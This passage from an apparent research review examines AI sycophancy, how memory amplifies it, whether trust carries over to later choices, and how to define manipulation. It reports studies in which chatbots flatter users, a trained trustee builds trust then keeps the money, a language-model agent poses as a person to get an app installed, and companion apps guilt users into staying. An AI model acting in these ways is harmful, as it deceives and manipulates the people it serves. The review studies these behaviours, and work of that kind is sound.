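| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| How much better people understood them than the chatbot did | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
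| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |

These effects are small. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.20 means that a random person from the neutral group has about a 56% chance of being more satisfied with their social life than one from the sycophantic group. The comparison is between two chatbots, so it does not show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

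The results support the idea that feeling understood leads people to rely on a chatbot. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot, perceived helpfulness for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, and the researchers did not randomise any of the three factors, so the figures are only suggestive. Greater certainty about one's own views did not explain the shift.

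Some evidence also supports the comparison with human company. The fall in social satisfaction correlated with how close the chatbot came to seeming as understanding as the people in participants' lives, but not with how understanding it seemed on its own. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18), and to feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

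The preference for advice from the chatbot appeared early and then held steady, so it is weak evidence that the effects of sycophancy accumulate. Users did feel more understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot. In the four-week trial, perceived understanding declined, and it declined fastest with the warmer assistants. One possible explanation is that people get used to a warm manner because it is the same every evening, whereas agreement always concerns whatever they have just said. The trials also differed in their topics, models and questions, any of which could explain the difference. Until someone tests warmth and agreement together, a modeller should not assume that the habituation curve for warmth also fits agreement.

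Ibrahim and colleagues then let 500 other people try all three chatbots for three turns each, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would therefore not remove sycophancy, since many would choose a sycophantic one for the rapport.

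### Measuring sycophancy without a right answer

Researchers can count how often a model accepts a false date, but they have no correct answer to check against when the question is whether someone should have left a dinner. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire for such cases in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They had 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a set of statements. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to rate alike, to reduce an initial pool of 30 statements to eight, in three groups.

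| Facet | Example | Correlation with trust in two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

In both samples the scale clearly separated chatbots instructed to be sycophantic from those instructed to challenge the user. A validated scale lets different laboratories compare results, and this one also shows that "sycophancy" covers behaviours that relate to trust in opposite ways. Suppose two assistants both score 4 out of 5 on agreement. One scores 2 on obsequiousness and 5 on excitement, while the other scores 4 on obsequiousness and 2 on excitement. Both score 3.5 overall, but the correlations suggest that people would trust the first one more. A developer who removed only the gushing compliments might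 make an assistant more trusted even though it still agreed with everything.

Agreement had no correlation with trust in Rehani's study, though it raised trust in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. This may be because Rehani's participants were reading other people's conversations, and an onlooker has less reason to like a chatbot's verdict than the person whose side it takes.

The scale also doesn't measure whether agreement is excessive. One of its items, "Disagreed with A's points", is scored in reverse, so an assistant that agrees with Ana because she is right gets the same score on that item as one that always agrees. Researchers need an outside standard to judge whether the facts justified the agreement.

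### Users who notice

Some users recognise sycophancy and therefore trust the system less. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Users described testing the assistant by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, pretending to be someone else, and putting the same question to another chatbot. One lost confidence after the assistant reversed its answers on topics from dental care to cars. Other users, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, welcomed the affirmation. People who post about sycophancy are more likely than most to have noticed it, so the study cannot show how common detection is.

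Friendliness may make flattery easier to spot. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which agreement lowered trust when the chatbot was very friendly, because people found it inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement improved a chatbot's perceived integrity less when its style was warm.

However, noticing sycophancy does not always protect people from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions two men who developed delusions over long conversations with chatbots. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept talking to them.

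### Can sycophancy mislead a perfect reasoner?

Chandra and colleagues ask whether such people must be reasoning badly. In their model, a user starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she gives the false view a probability of 0.7, she voices it 70% of the time.
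2. The chatbot draws two new facts. Each supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the false view with probability 0.4.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, which means that it claims whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

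A "naive" user reasons without error but assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each reply supporting the false view multiplies her odds on it by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each reply supporting the truth divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false view after 12 more replies for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the probability that this ever happens is (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

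Now let π be 0.5, the lower end of the 50–70% range that Chandra and colleagues take as a rough estimate for leading models. If b is her belief in the false view, the next reply supports it with probability

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × b = 0.2 + 0.5b

At b = 0.5 this probability is 0.45, so the conversation still favours the truth. Two unlucky replies raise b to 0.69 and the probability to 0.55, so the conversation now favours the false view, even though the chatbot aims only to agree with her each time. In simulations of 100 rounds, the share of users who became 99% sure of the false view rose with π and reached one half at π = 1.

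Banning invented facts helps but does not solve the problem. When a user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot offers a supporting fact 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can offer one whenever at least one of its two facts supports that view, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an "informed" user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot works and estimates π from its replies while working out the answer to her question. She did much better, but a chatbot that sometimes invented facts still misled her more often than an impartial one did when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, she could easily detect the flattery. A chatbot that only selected among true facts misled her more often than an impartial one when π was 0.2 or higher, probably because selection is harder to detect.

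Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the informed user's risk. If she starts at even odds and models her source correctly, she has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false view, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible at the start. A risk as high as one half therefore requires a false belief about the chatbot.

The naive user has perfect memory, attention and reasoning, so harm does not require bounded rationality if that term means limits on those abilities. But like the shoppers in the model of glossy products, she does not know how the system makes its choices. However, in the model she has no other source of information, and the chatbot receives new evidence in every round. In practice, Ana could ask a doctor, and the chatbot might run out of facts.

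### What memory does to the model

A chatbot needs some indication of what a user thinks before it can side with them, and stored memories supply that before the user has said anything. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models overuse personal information, with 1,700 questions about 20 users based on long records of dialogue. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%, but those scores cover irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers as well as sycophancy. In the sycophancy tests, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements related to the user's profile fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. The models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention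 as the question, even after adjusting for length.

Sycophancy depends a good deal on the form of the memory. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question in a new conversation. Some models received the whole earlier conversation, and others received short notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

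| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

For the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, totalling 47 tokens (words or parts of words). Bensal and colleagues suggest that the notes keep the user's belief but omit the assistant's correction. If Ana said that her notice period was one month and the assistant told her it was three, the note might read "Believes her notice period is one month". Consistent with this, Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the mistaken belief in the earlier conversation (43.7% and 42.1% on moral questions). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

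Accurate notes had a similar influence. When the user's stored belief was correct, models that had been wrong switched to the right answer in 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of scientific ones. Memory seems to make models defer to the user whether the user is right or wrong. The moral results may overstate the problem, because a model could read a note about someone's values as a guide to whose values to apply. Bensal and colleagues chose dilemmas on which most people agree, which makes this explanation less convincing but does not rule it out.

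Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a student's history. A memory profile distilled from that history increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama did become more agreeable when it received full conversations, including synthetic ones that had nothing to do with the student, so a long context can increase agreement even if it contains no information about the user.

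GPT-5.1's stability here is compatible with GPT-5.2's large shift on moral questions. Bensal's notes contained a belief directly relevant to the question, whereas a student's two-week profile may have contained little about the dispute.

### What memory does to the user

None of these benchmarks measures changes in users, and memory had few detectable effects on users in the four-week trial. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly understood even though the chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so a user's rapport with a chatbot can grow without it.

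Memory could still affect users indirectly by making the assistant agree with them more often, but the average effect might be hard to detect. Suppose memory raises the share of disputes in which the assistant wrongly takes Ana's side from 5% to 40%, and each such conversation raises her trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, as in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Her trust after a dispute would then be only about 0.15 points higher on average. A trial that randomised both memory and agreement could test this if the stored notes were about the disputes being discussed.

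The effect on beliefs could be much larger if stored notes go out of date. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no memory, so when a wavering user voices the true view, a sycophantic reply supports the truth. Suppose instead that it keeps a note that she holds the false view, and that every sycophantic reply supports that view. With π at 0.5, each reply favours the false view with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, whatever she says. A naive user would gain 0.4 replies' worth of false evidence per round on average, and would be 99% sure of the false view after about 30 rounds. An explicit retraction could prevent this if the system recorded it, as Mem0 usually seems to have done when users accepted a correction. But a user who is starting to have doubts may never say so outright, and the assistant would keep supporting her earlier view.

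## Whether trust built earlier changes later choices

Most of the chatbot trials measured trust and attachment through ratings, but what users do next matters more. A month of good experiences may lead Ana to trust her assistant, but that trust has little practical effect unless it makes her more likely to follow the assistant's next piece of advice. If it does, whoever controls the assistant can exploit it.

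To test this, researchers would give two groups different histories, h₁ (which builds trust) and h₀ (which does not), and later put the same request, r, to both. The carryover is

P(person complies | r, h₁) − P(person complies | r, h₀)

Both groups have to get the same request, made in the same tone. If the assistant was warm to one group all month and is still warm when it makes the request, the difference in compliance may come from its current warmth rather than from trust built earlier.

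### A trustee trained to profit

In the repeated trust game, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. The trustee can also keep all 30 and leave the investor with 10, but the investor will then probably send less in the next round.

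*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) trained a program to play the trustee against human investors, who earned one cent per unit.

1. They had 232 people play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
2. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads events in order and carries a summary forward, to predict what these people would send next.
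3. They trained the program, which they call the adversary, by reinforcement learning against this network, because training it directly on people would have taken too many games.

The network summarizes a player as a list of numbers, x, and updates it after every round from the player's last choice and the repayment. Its predictions depend on the past only through x. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists three cells for the trust-game network, so it had to summarize a player's whole history in three numbers, none of which is labelled "trust". In the live games, the network tracked the real person's choices and passed x to the adversary, which then chose a repayment.

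One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rounds remain and it holds 30 units. If it returns nothing, the investor sends 4 units in the last round, and it ends with 30 + 12 = 42. If it returns half, the investor sends 12, and it ends with 15 + 36 = 51. The adversary therefore earns more by building trust for one more round and then keeping everything.

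The trained adversary behaved much like this with 209 new players. It repaid a lot early on, including up to 75% to people who had sent very little, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. A second version, which aimed for equal earnings at the end of the game, played 155 people and left a smaller earnings gap between the players than either of the other trustees.

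However, a random trustee is fairly easy to beat. Its repayments average 50%, so a trustee that always returned 25% would also earn more, unless people sent it at least a third less. To show that its gains came from building trust and then exploiting it, the adversary would have to earn more than a trustee using the best fixed repayment rate.

The games with random repayments are cleaner evidence of carryover because the request was the same in every round and chance determined the previous repayment. People generally sent more after a larger repayment. But this carryover spans a single round, and some players may have been returning a favour rather than expecting more money back.

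The adversary also needed a good model of the people it played. In another experiment, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares. The adversary had to assign 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. It got people to pick its target square 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data reached only 58% against the simulated humans. The robot that expected people to do the opposite of its advice also depended on how well its model matched people.

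Later work has used language models in such games. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, against GPT-5.2. They cooperated with it a lot, at first about as much as people in an earlier study had cooperated with each other. Participants could chat with the model, whereas the trust-game adversary could influence people only through repayments. Anwar and Georgalos studied how chat affects cooperation, but did not test how far a trained system could exploit that cooperation.

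### A week of messages before a request

The people who run romance scams evidently believe that trust built early affects what victims do later. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, before anyone asked the victim for money.

They also ran an experiment, completed by 22 people, most of them from a university community. For seven days, each participant texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed both were human, but one was a language-model agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

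In a survey at the end, participants trusted the agent more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The difference was statistically significant for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020), but not for reliability (p = 0.076). The agent's request succeeded with 46% of participants and the human's with 18%.

Among 22 people, those percentages mean that about ten complied with the agent and four with the human. Everyone received both requests, so the statistical strength of the difference depends on how many people complied with both. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, 0.07 if three did, and 0.18 if none did. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test for it, so the compliance result is suggestive at best.

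Even a larger sample would not have shown whether earlier trust affected the later choice, because the human and the agent made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with a different pretext. The agent also wrote its own request, which may have been more persuasive. Participants rated their trust after the request, so the request itself could have changed the ratings.

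The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and took part as part of their job. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers might have done better. The experiment still shows that a language model can win more trust over a week than a moderately motivated person can, at least while people think it is human.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, can ask a user who is about to leave to stay a little longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations with each app and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

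They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. The average across all six apps is 31%. These rates come from brief conversations with a simulated user, and an app may respond differently to someone it has talked to for months.

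To measure how a companion's reply to a goodbye affects people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with one for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
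| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the neutral one. The paper describes the largest increase as fourteenfold, but the averages in the table show a sixteenfold increase in messages for the hint and only a sixfold increase in time.

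This is good evidence that a reply can delay someone's departure, but it provides little evidence about trust, because everyone had the same kind of conversation beforehand and only the last message differed. Curiosity and anger statistically accounted for part of the effect, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Many of them were apparently following the etiquette of a human goodbye, even though they had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

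De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect after such a short acquaintance. It could affect someone like Ana more, since people in the four-week trial grew sadder about their conversations ending. But the tactic may also reduce goodwill. In a final experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

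### Forty answers and almost no carryover

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, provide the main evidence against carryover. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong, with explanations that a language model had written to make the wrong answers convincing. Participants saw the questions in random order and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

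If trust carries over, a correct answer should raise the rating of the next one. The researchers fitted a regression with the type of the current answer, the type of the previous answer and the interaction between them. Its coefficients imply these average ratings:

| | Previous answer wrong | Previous answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer wrong | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Current answer correct | 4.75 | 4.74 |

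Fan and colleagues conclude that trust depends mainly on the current explanation and that little carries over in the short term. The current answer made a difference of 0.37 points, and the previous one made a difference of 0.01.

Even with 8,200 ratings, the test could miss a small carryover of trust, because participants trusted a correct answer only 0.37 points more than a wrong one. If half of that difference had lasted until the next question, the effect would have been about 0.19 points, and if a tenth had lasted, about 0.04. Assuming that ratings had a standard deviation of around 1.6, the standard error on the effect of the previous answer would be roughly 0.05, so the result rules out a carryover of half but not of a tenth.

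Trust also fell over the session, by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points in all. Fan and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure to misleading explanations. Tiredness could also explain the decline, and the study had no comparison group that saw mostly correct answers.

They report a much larger effect for streaks. After ten detected attacks in a row, average trust in the next answer was close to 2, and after ten correct answers with benign explanations it was above 5.8. But they counted an attack as detected if the participant had rated the answer 3 or lower. Someone who gives every answer a 2 will produce long streaks of "detections" followed by another 2, with no change in trust. The streaks may therefore reflect how sceptical participants were from the start more than how their trust changed.

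### What could reconcile these results

Feedback probably explains much of the disagreement. In the trust game, people see after every round how much the trustee has returned. The robot that lifted bottles before the wine glass also earned trust through successes people could see. Fan's participants rated an answer and moved on, and the procedure includes no step that told them whether it was right, so a convincing wrong answer gave them no reason to trust the next one less. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, reports that most studies find people adapting to how their partner behaves, though earlier beliefs about the partner can persist. Partners who are consistently fair or unfair change those beliefs more than partners who repay at random. On this account, Ana's trust should carry over after her landlord confirms the notice period, but hardly at all after advice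 she never gets to check.

The experiments also differed in what people had to trust. An investor has no argument to examine, so they can only judge the partner. Fan's participants could judge each answer by its explanation, and they cited the explanation as their reason for trust in about 65% of ratings. Similarly, Ana may follow advice about her lease because the reasoning looks sound, regardless of what she thinks of the assistant.

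Even so, participants in Fan's study who began with strong trust in AI rated both correct answers (5.78) and wrong ones (4.61) higher than other participants did. Most people's overall trust in AI did not change over the 40 questions. The lack of carryover from one question to the next is therefore compatible with a lasting level of trust that 45 minutes of unverified answers did little to change.

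*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and how far it tailored its arguments to the user. With each version, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to the chatbot. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted the final decision. If this holds more widely, the emotional trust that rose most in the romance-scam experiment may not be the kind that makes people follow advice on a factual question.

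Liking a chatbot may well affect how people respond to its requests more than how they judge its answers about law or medicine. Declining to install an app that a friend recommends, or leaving while a companion is still talking, can feel rude, and there is no correct answer to consult. Liking may even carry over from one chatbot to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports a month-long study in which people's views of their own AI companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot that was new to them. Some people may think well of every chatbot, which would produce the same correlation.

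Trust seems to change later choices even after brief contact. The trust game has only ten rounds, and investors responded to a repayment in the next round. A longer relationship may matter more for attachment, or for trust in advice whose results take weeks to appear.

### A trial that would isolate carryover

*Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016) came fairly close to the design needed to test whether earlier trust changes later choices. In the study, 320 people each played two 50-round games with a programmed partner they believed was a person. Each person kept the same partner for both games, and some partners were more trustworthy than others. People's trust in their partner after the first game predicted how often they cooperated in the second, though it explained only 10% of the variation. But the partners also kept their strategies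 in the second game, so people could have been responding to what their partner was doing then. Switching all the partners to one strategy before the second game would have removed this problem.

The later request can also vary by accident. In an exploratory analysis, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares people's first decision, before the assistant had any track record, with their last, after it had been helpful. On the decisions where the person and the assistant disagreed, the assistant was correct 63% of the time at the start and 49% at the end, so the analysis had to adjust for the difference. Giving everyone the same final question would make the adjustment unnecessary.

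A trial could begin with a conversational assistant answering participants' practical questions for two weeks, using only questions with checkable answers. The assistant would be right 95% of the time for a random half of the participants and 65% of the time for the rest, and everyone would learn the correct answer the next day. A week later, all participants would receive the same prewritten recommendation, for instance to choose one of two small cash prizes whose values they cannot easily compare. The recommended prize would be slightly worse, so following the advice would cost the participant something. Half of each group would receive the recommendation from the assistant they know and half from a new one with a different name.

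Including the new assistant separates trust in a particular partner from trust in AI generally. Suppose these shares of people follow the recommendation:

| | Familiar assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier assistant was right 95% of the time | 60% | 48% |
| Earlier assistant was right 65% of the time | 40% | 40% |

The total carryover with the familiar assistant is 20 percentage points. Eight of those points also appear with the new assistant, so the other 12 are specific to the familiar one. For an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference, researchers would need about 95 people in each of the two groups. For the same chance of detecting the 12-point difference, they would need about 530 people in each of the four groups.

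The researchers should ask about trust before they make the recommendation, but only in a random half of each group, because the question might make people wary. Repeating the recommendation with new participants after a day or a month would show how quickly the carryover fades. Withholding the correct answers from some participants would test whether feedback explains the difference between the trust game and Fan's study.

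An assistant's past accuracy is a good reason to follow its later advice, even if that advice turns out badly. The trial therefore needs another group whose assistant is right only 65% of the time but is warm and complimentary throughout the two weeks. The assistant would give its final recommendation in the same plain wording used for the other groups. If this group followed the recommendation more often than people whose 65% assistant had been businesslike, the earlier friendliness would have changed a later choice even though the assistant was no more reliable.

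## When steering trust or rapport counts as manipulation

Many observers would suspect manipulation if two weeks of compliments led people to follow a slightly bad recommendation, but few would if two weeks of correct answers had the same effect. A definition of manipulation has to account for this difference and apply to systems that change different user states by different means.

| Case | State moved | Modelled explicitly? | Who gained | Limit of reasoning used | Could users tell? | Would they endorse it? |
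|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that clears the bottles before the glass | Trust, before it reaches for the glass | Yes | The team | Generalising from easy objects to a hard one | They saw every success | Probably |
| Simulated search robot that misleads people who distrust it | Trust, downwards | Yes | The mission, whose goal the person shares | An assumed habit of doing the opposite | No, the advice looks like an honest error | Unknown, as no people took part |
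| REA, the estate agent that makes small talk | Closeness and, for extroverts, trust | Yes | The interviewer, and perhaps the buyer | Judging competence from chat | They could hear the small talk but not its purpose | Plausibly |
| Models trained on simulated users' approval | Approval, often by feeding an existing habit | No | The model, in reward | Wanting validation, and missing hidden errors | Not when a booking failed out of sight | Unlikely |
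| Warm assistant in the four-week trial | Attachment and feeling understood | No, the setting stayed fixed | Nobody directly | Responding to human-like cues | They could notice the warmth | Unclear, though 93% enjoyed taking part |
| Sycophantic chatbots | Trust, and preference for the chatbot's advice | No | Whoever profits from return visits | Taking agreement for good judgement | Some could | Many chose one without knowing its effects |
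| Program in the trust game | Willingness to send money | Partly, in three unlabelled numbers | The program | Expecting early generosity to last | Only once repayments fell | Unlikely |
| Agent that texted for a week, posing as a person | Trust and felt connection | Not reported | A scammer, if one had used it | Taking a week's attention for sincerity | No | Very unlikely |
| Companion apps' replies to a goodbye | Willingness to leave | Unknown | The app's owner | Curiosity and politeness | Often | Unlikely, as many felt manipulated |

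The last two columns rest largely on inference, because researchers seldom asked people whether they approved of what a system had done to them. The table still shows that whether a system explicitly models trust is a poor guide to whether it manipulates people. The table-clearing robot tracked trust and used it for the team's benefit, while the models that learned to encourage gambling had no trust variable.

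### Flatterers, teachers and therapists

The argument for calling this kind of steering manipulation is that an AI system's social cues reveal little about whether it deserves trust. When a busy colleague stops to help Ana, he gives up time he could have spent on his own work, so his help is some evidence that he will look after her interests. An assistant can be just as warm before a wrong answer as before a right one. People in the four-week trial still responded to the warmth, although it came with more sycophancy and did not make them feel that the help was better.

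Someone usually gains from steering a user's trust or rapport, too. Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika, a companion app, asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them.

But teachers and counsellors also build rapport on purpose, and few people object. A maths teacher wants her pupils to enjoy her lessons because they will then attempt harder problems. A counsellor is kind to a client who smokes because a client who feels judged may not come back. Their friendliness is not evidence that the algebra or the medical advice is right, and they are paid for their work, but they build rapport openly and for the other person's good.

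This comparison is a better defense of some assistants than of others. A therapist could earn more from a client who never got better, which is one reason the profession has codes of conduct and supervision. An assistant resembles a good therapist if it aims at the user's progress and someone checks that it does. One trained on approval or time spent has a different aim. Both might write Ana the same sympathetic sentence after a bad day, so the wording alone cannot show whether the kindness is manipulative.

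### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine four criteria that a definition might use.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives in a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from causes to effects. For an assistant trained on ratings, one path runs from its reply to how much Ana likes the assistant, and then to her thumbs-up. Because that path ends in reward, the assistant has an incentive to control how much she likes it, though it may never learn to do so. A model can also manipulate people without any such incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it trained on.

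Requiring intent is meant to separate a pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. One way to check for intent is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes. The simulated search robot passes this test, because it stopped giving misleading advice when researchers assumed that people ignore a robot they distrust instead of doing the opposite of what it advises. The assistant in the four-week trial fails, because its steering vector was fixed and it would have stayed equally warm even if warmth had driven people away.

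Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and as coercion if people do not. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, doubts that manipulation has to be hidden. In his example, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still be swayed. He also objects that defining manipulation as hidden invites companies to tell users to be more alert, when the companies should change what they do. The cases partly support him, since two of the men who developed delusions suspected their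 chatbots of sycophancy and kept talking to them.

On one account that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it, but it is hard to choose the baseline for that comparison. They also criticise Mirror, a simulation framework for recommenders, for treating any significant change in preferences as manipulation. However, if the definition of manipulation leaves out harm altogether, it could include software that chooses the order of maths exercises, because the software's purpose is to change what students believe about maths.

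The four criteria give different answers for the cases.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading search robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, if people really do the opposite |
| Warm assistant in the trial | No | Not on the system's part | Partial | None detected on average |
| Sycophantic chatbot | Yes, if trained on approval | Unclear | Partial | Some: people became less willing to make amends |
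| Trust-game program | Yes | Yes | Until repayments fell | Yes, in money |

Only the trust-game program clearly meets all four criteria. If the simulation is right about how people react, the person the robot misleads ends up safer, so the robot's behavior would not count as manipulation under a definition that required harm. Most people would still want to know that a robot was lying to them for their own safety. Carroll and colleagues do not choose which combination of the criteria amounts to manipulation, and they conclude that the field has neither an agreed definition nor reliable ways to measure it.

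### Bypassing rationality

Definitions based on bounded rationality focus on how the influence works. Carroll and colleagues cite Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting vulnerabilities in someone's decision-making. A broader definition is influence that bypasses rationality, which usually means bypassing conscious deliberation. A typical example is guilt-tripping someone into donating to charity.

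Klenk, drawing on earlier critics, objects that the broader version covers both too much and too little. It covers ordinary testimony, such as when a neighbour tells Ana that the bins go out on Tuesday and she believes him because he seems credible. She doesn't deliberate, but he hasn't manipulated her. The definition also misses charm and peer pressure, which can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reasoning. Someone who gives in to her friends may have thought hard about what refusing would do to the friendship.

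The point about testimony matters more here, because much of Ana's trust in an assistant is trust in what it tells her, even when the assistant is perfectly reliable. The point about charm is less damaging to a definition based on mental shortcuts, because charm arguably works through the shortcut of assuming, as people tend to, that someone they like is on their side. But anyone who defends such a definition then has to explain how trusting someone because you like them differs from trusting a neighbour because of their good record.

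Klenk describes a proposal by Kenton and colleagues that counts an influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, uses trickery or applies pressure. Any one of these is enough, so adding trickery and pressure as alternatives does not stop the definition from covering testimony.

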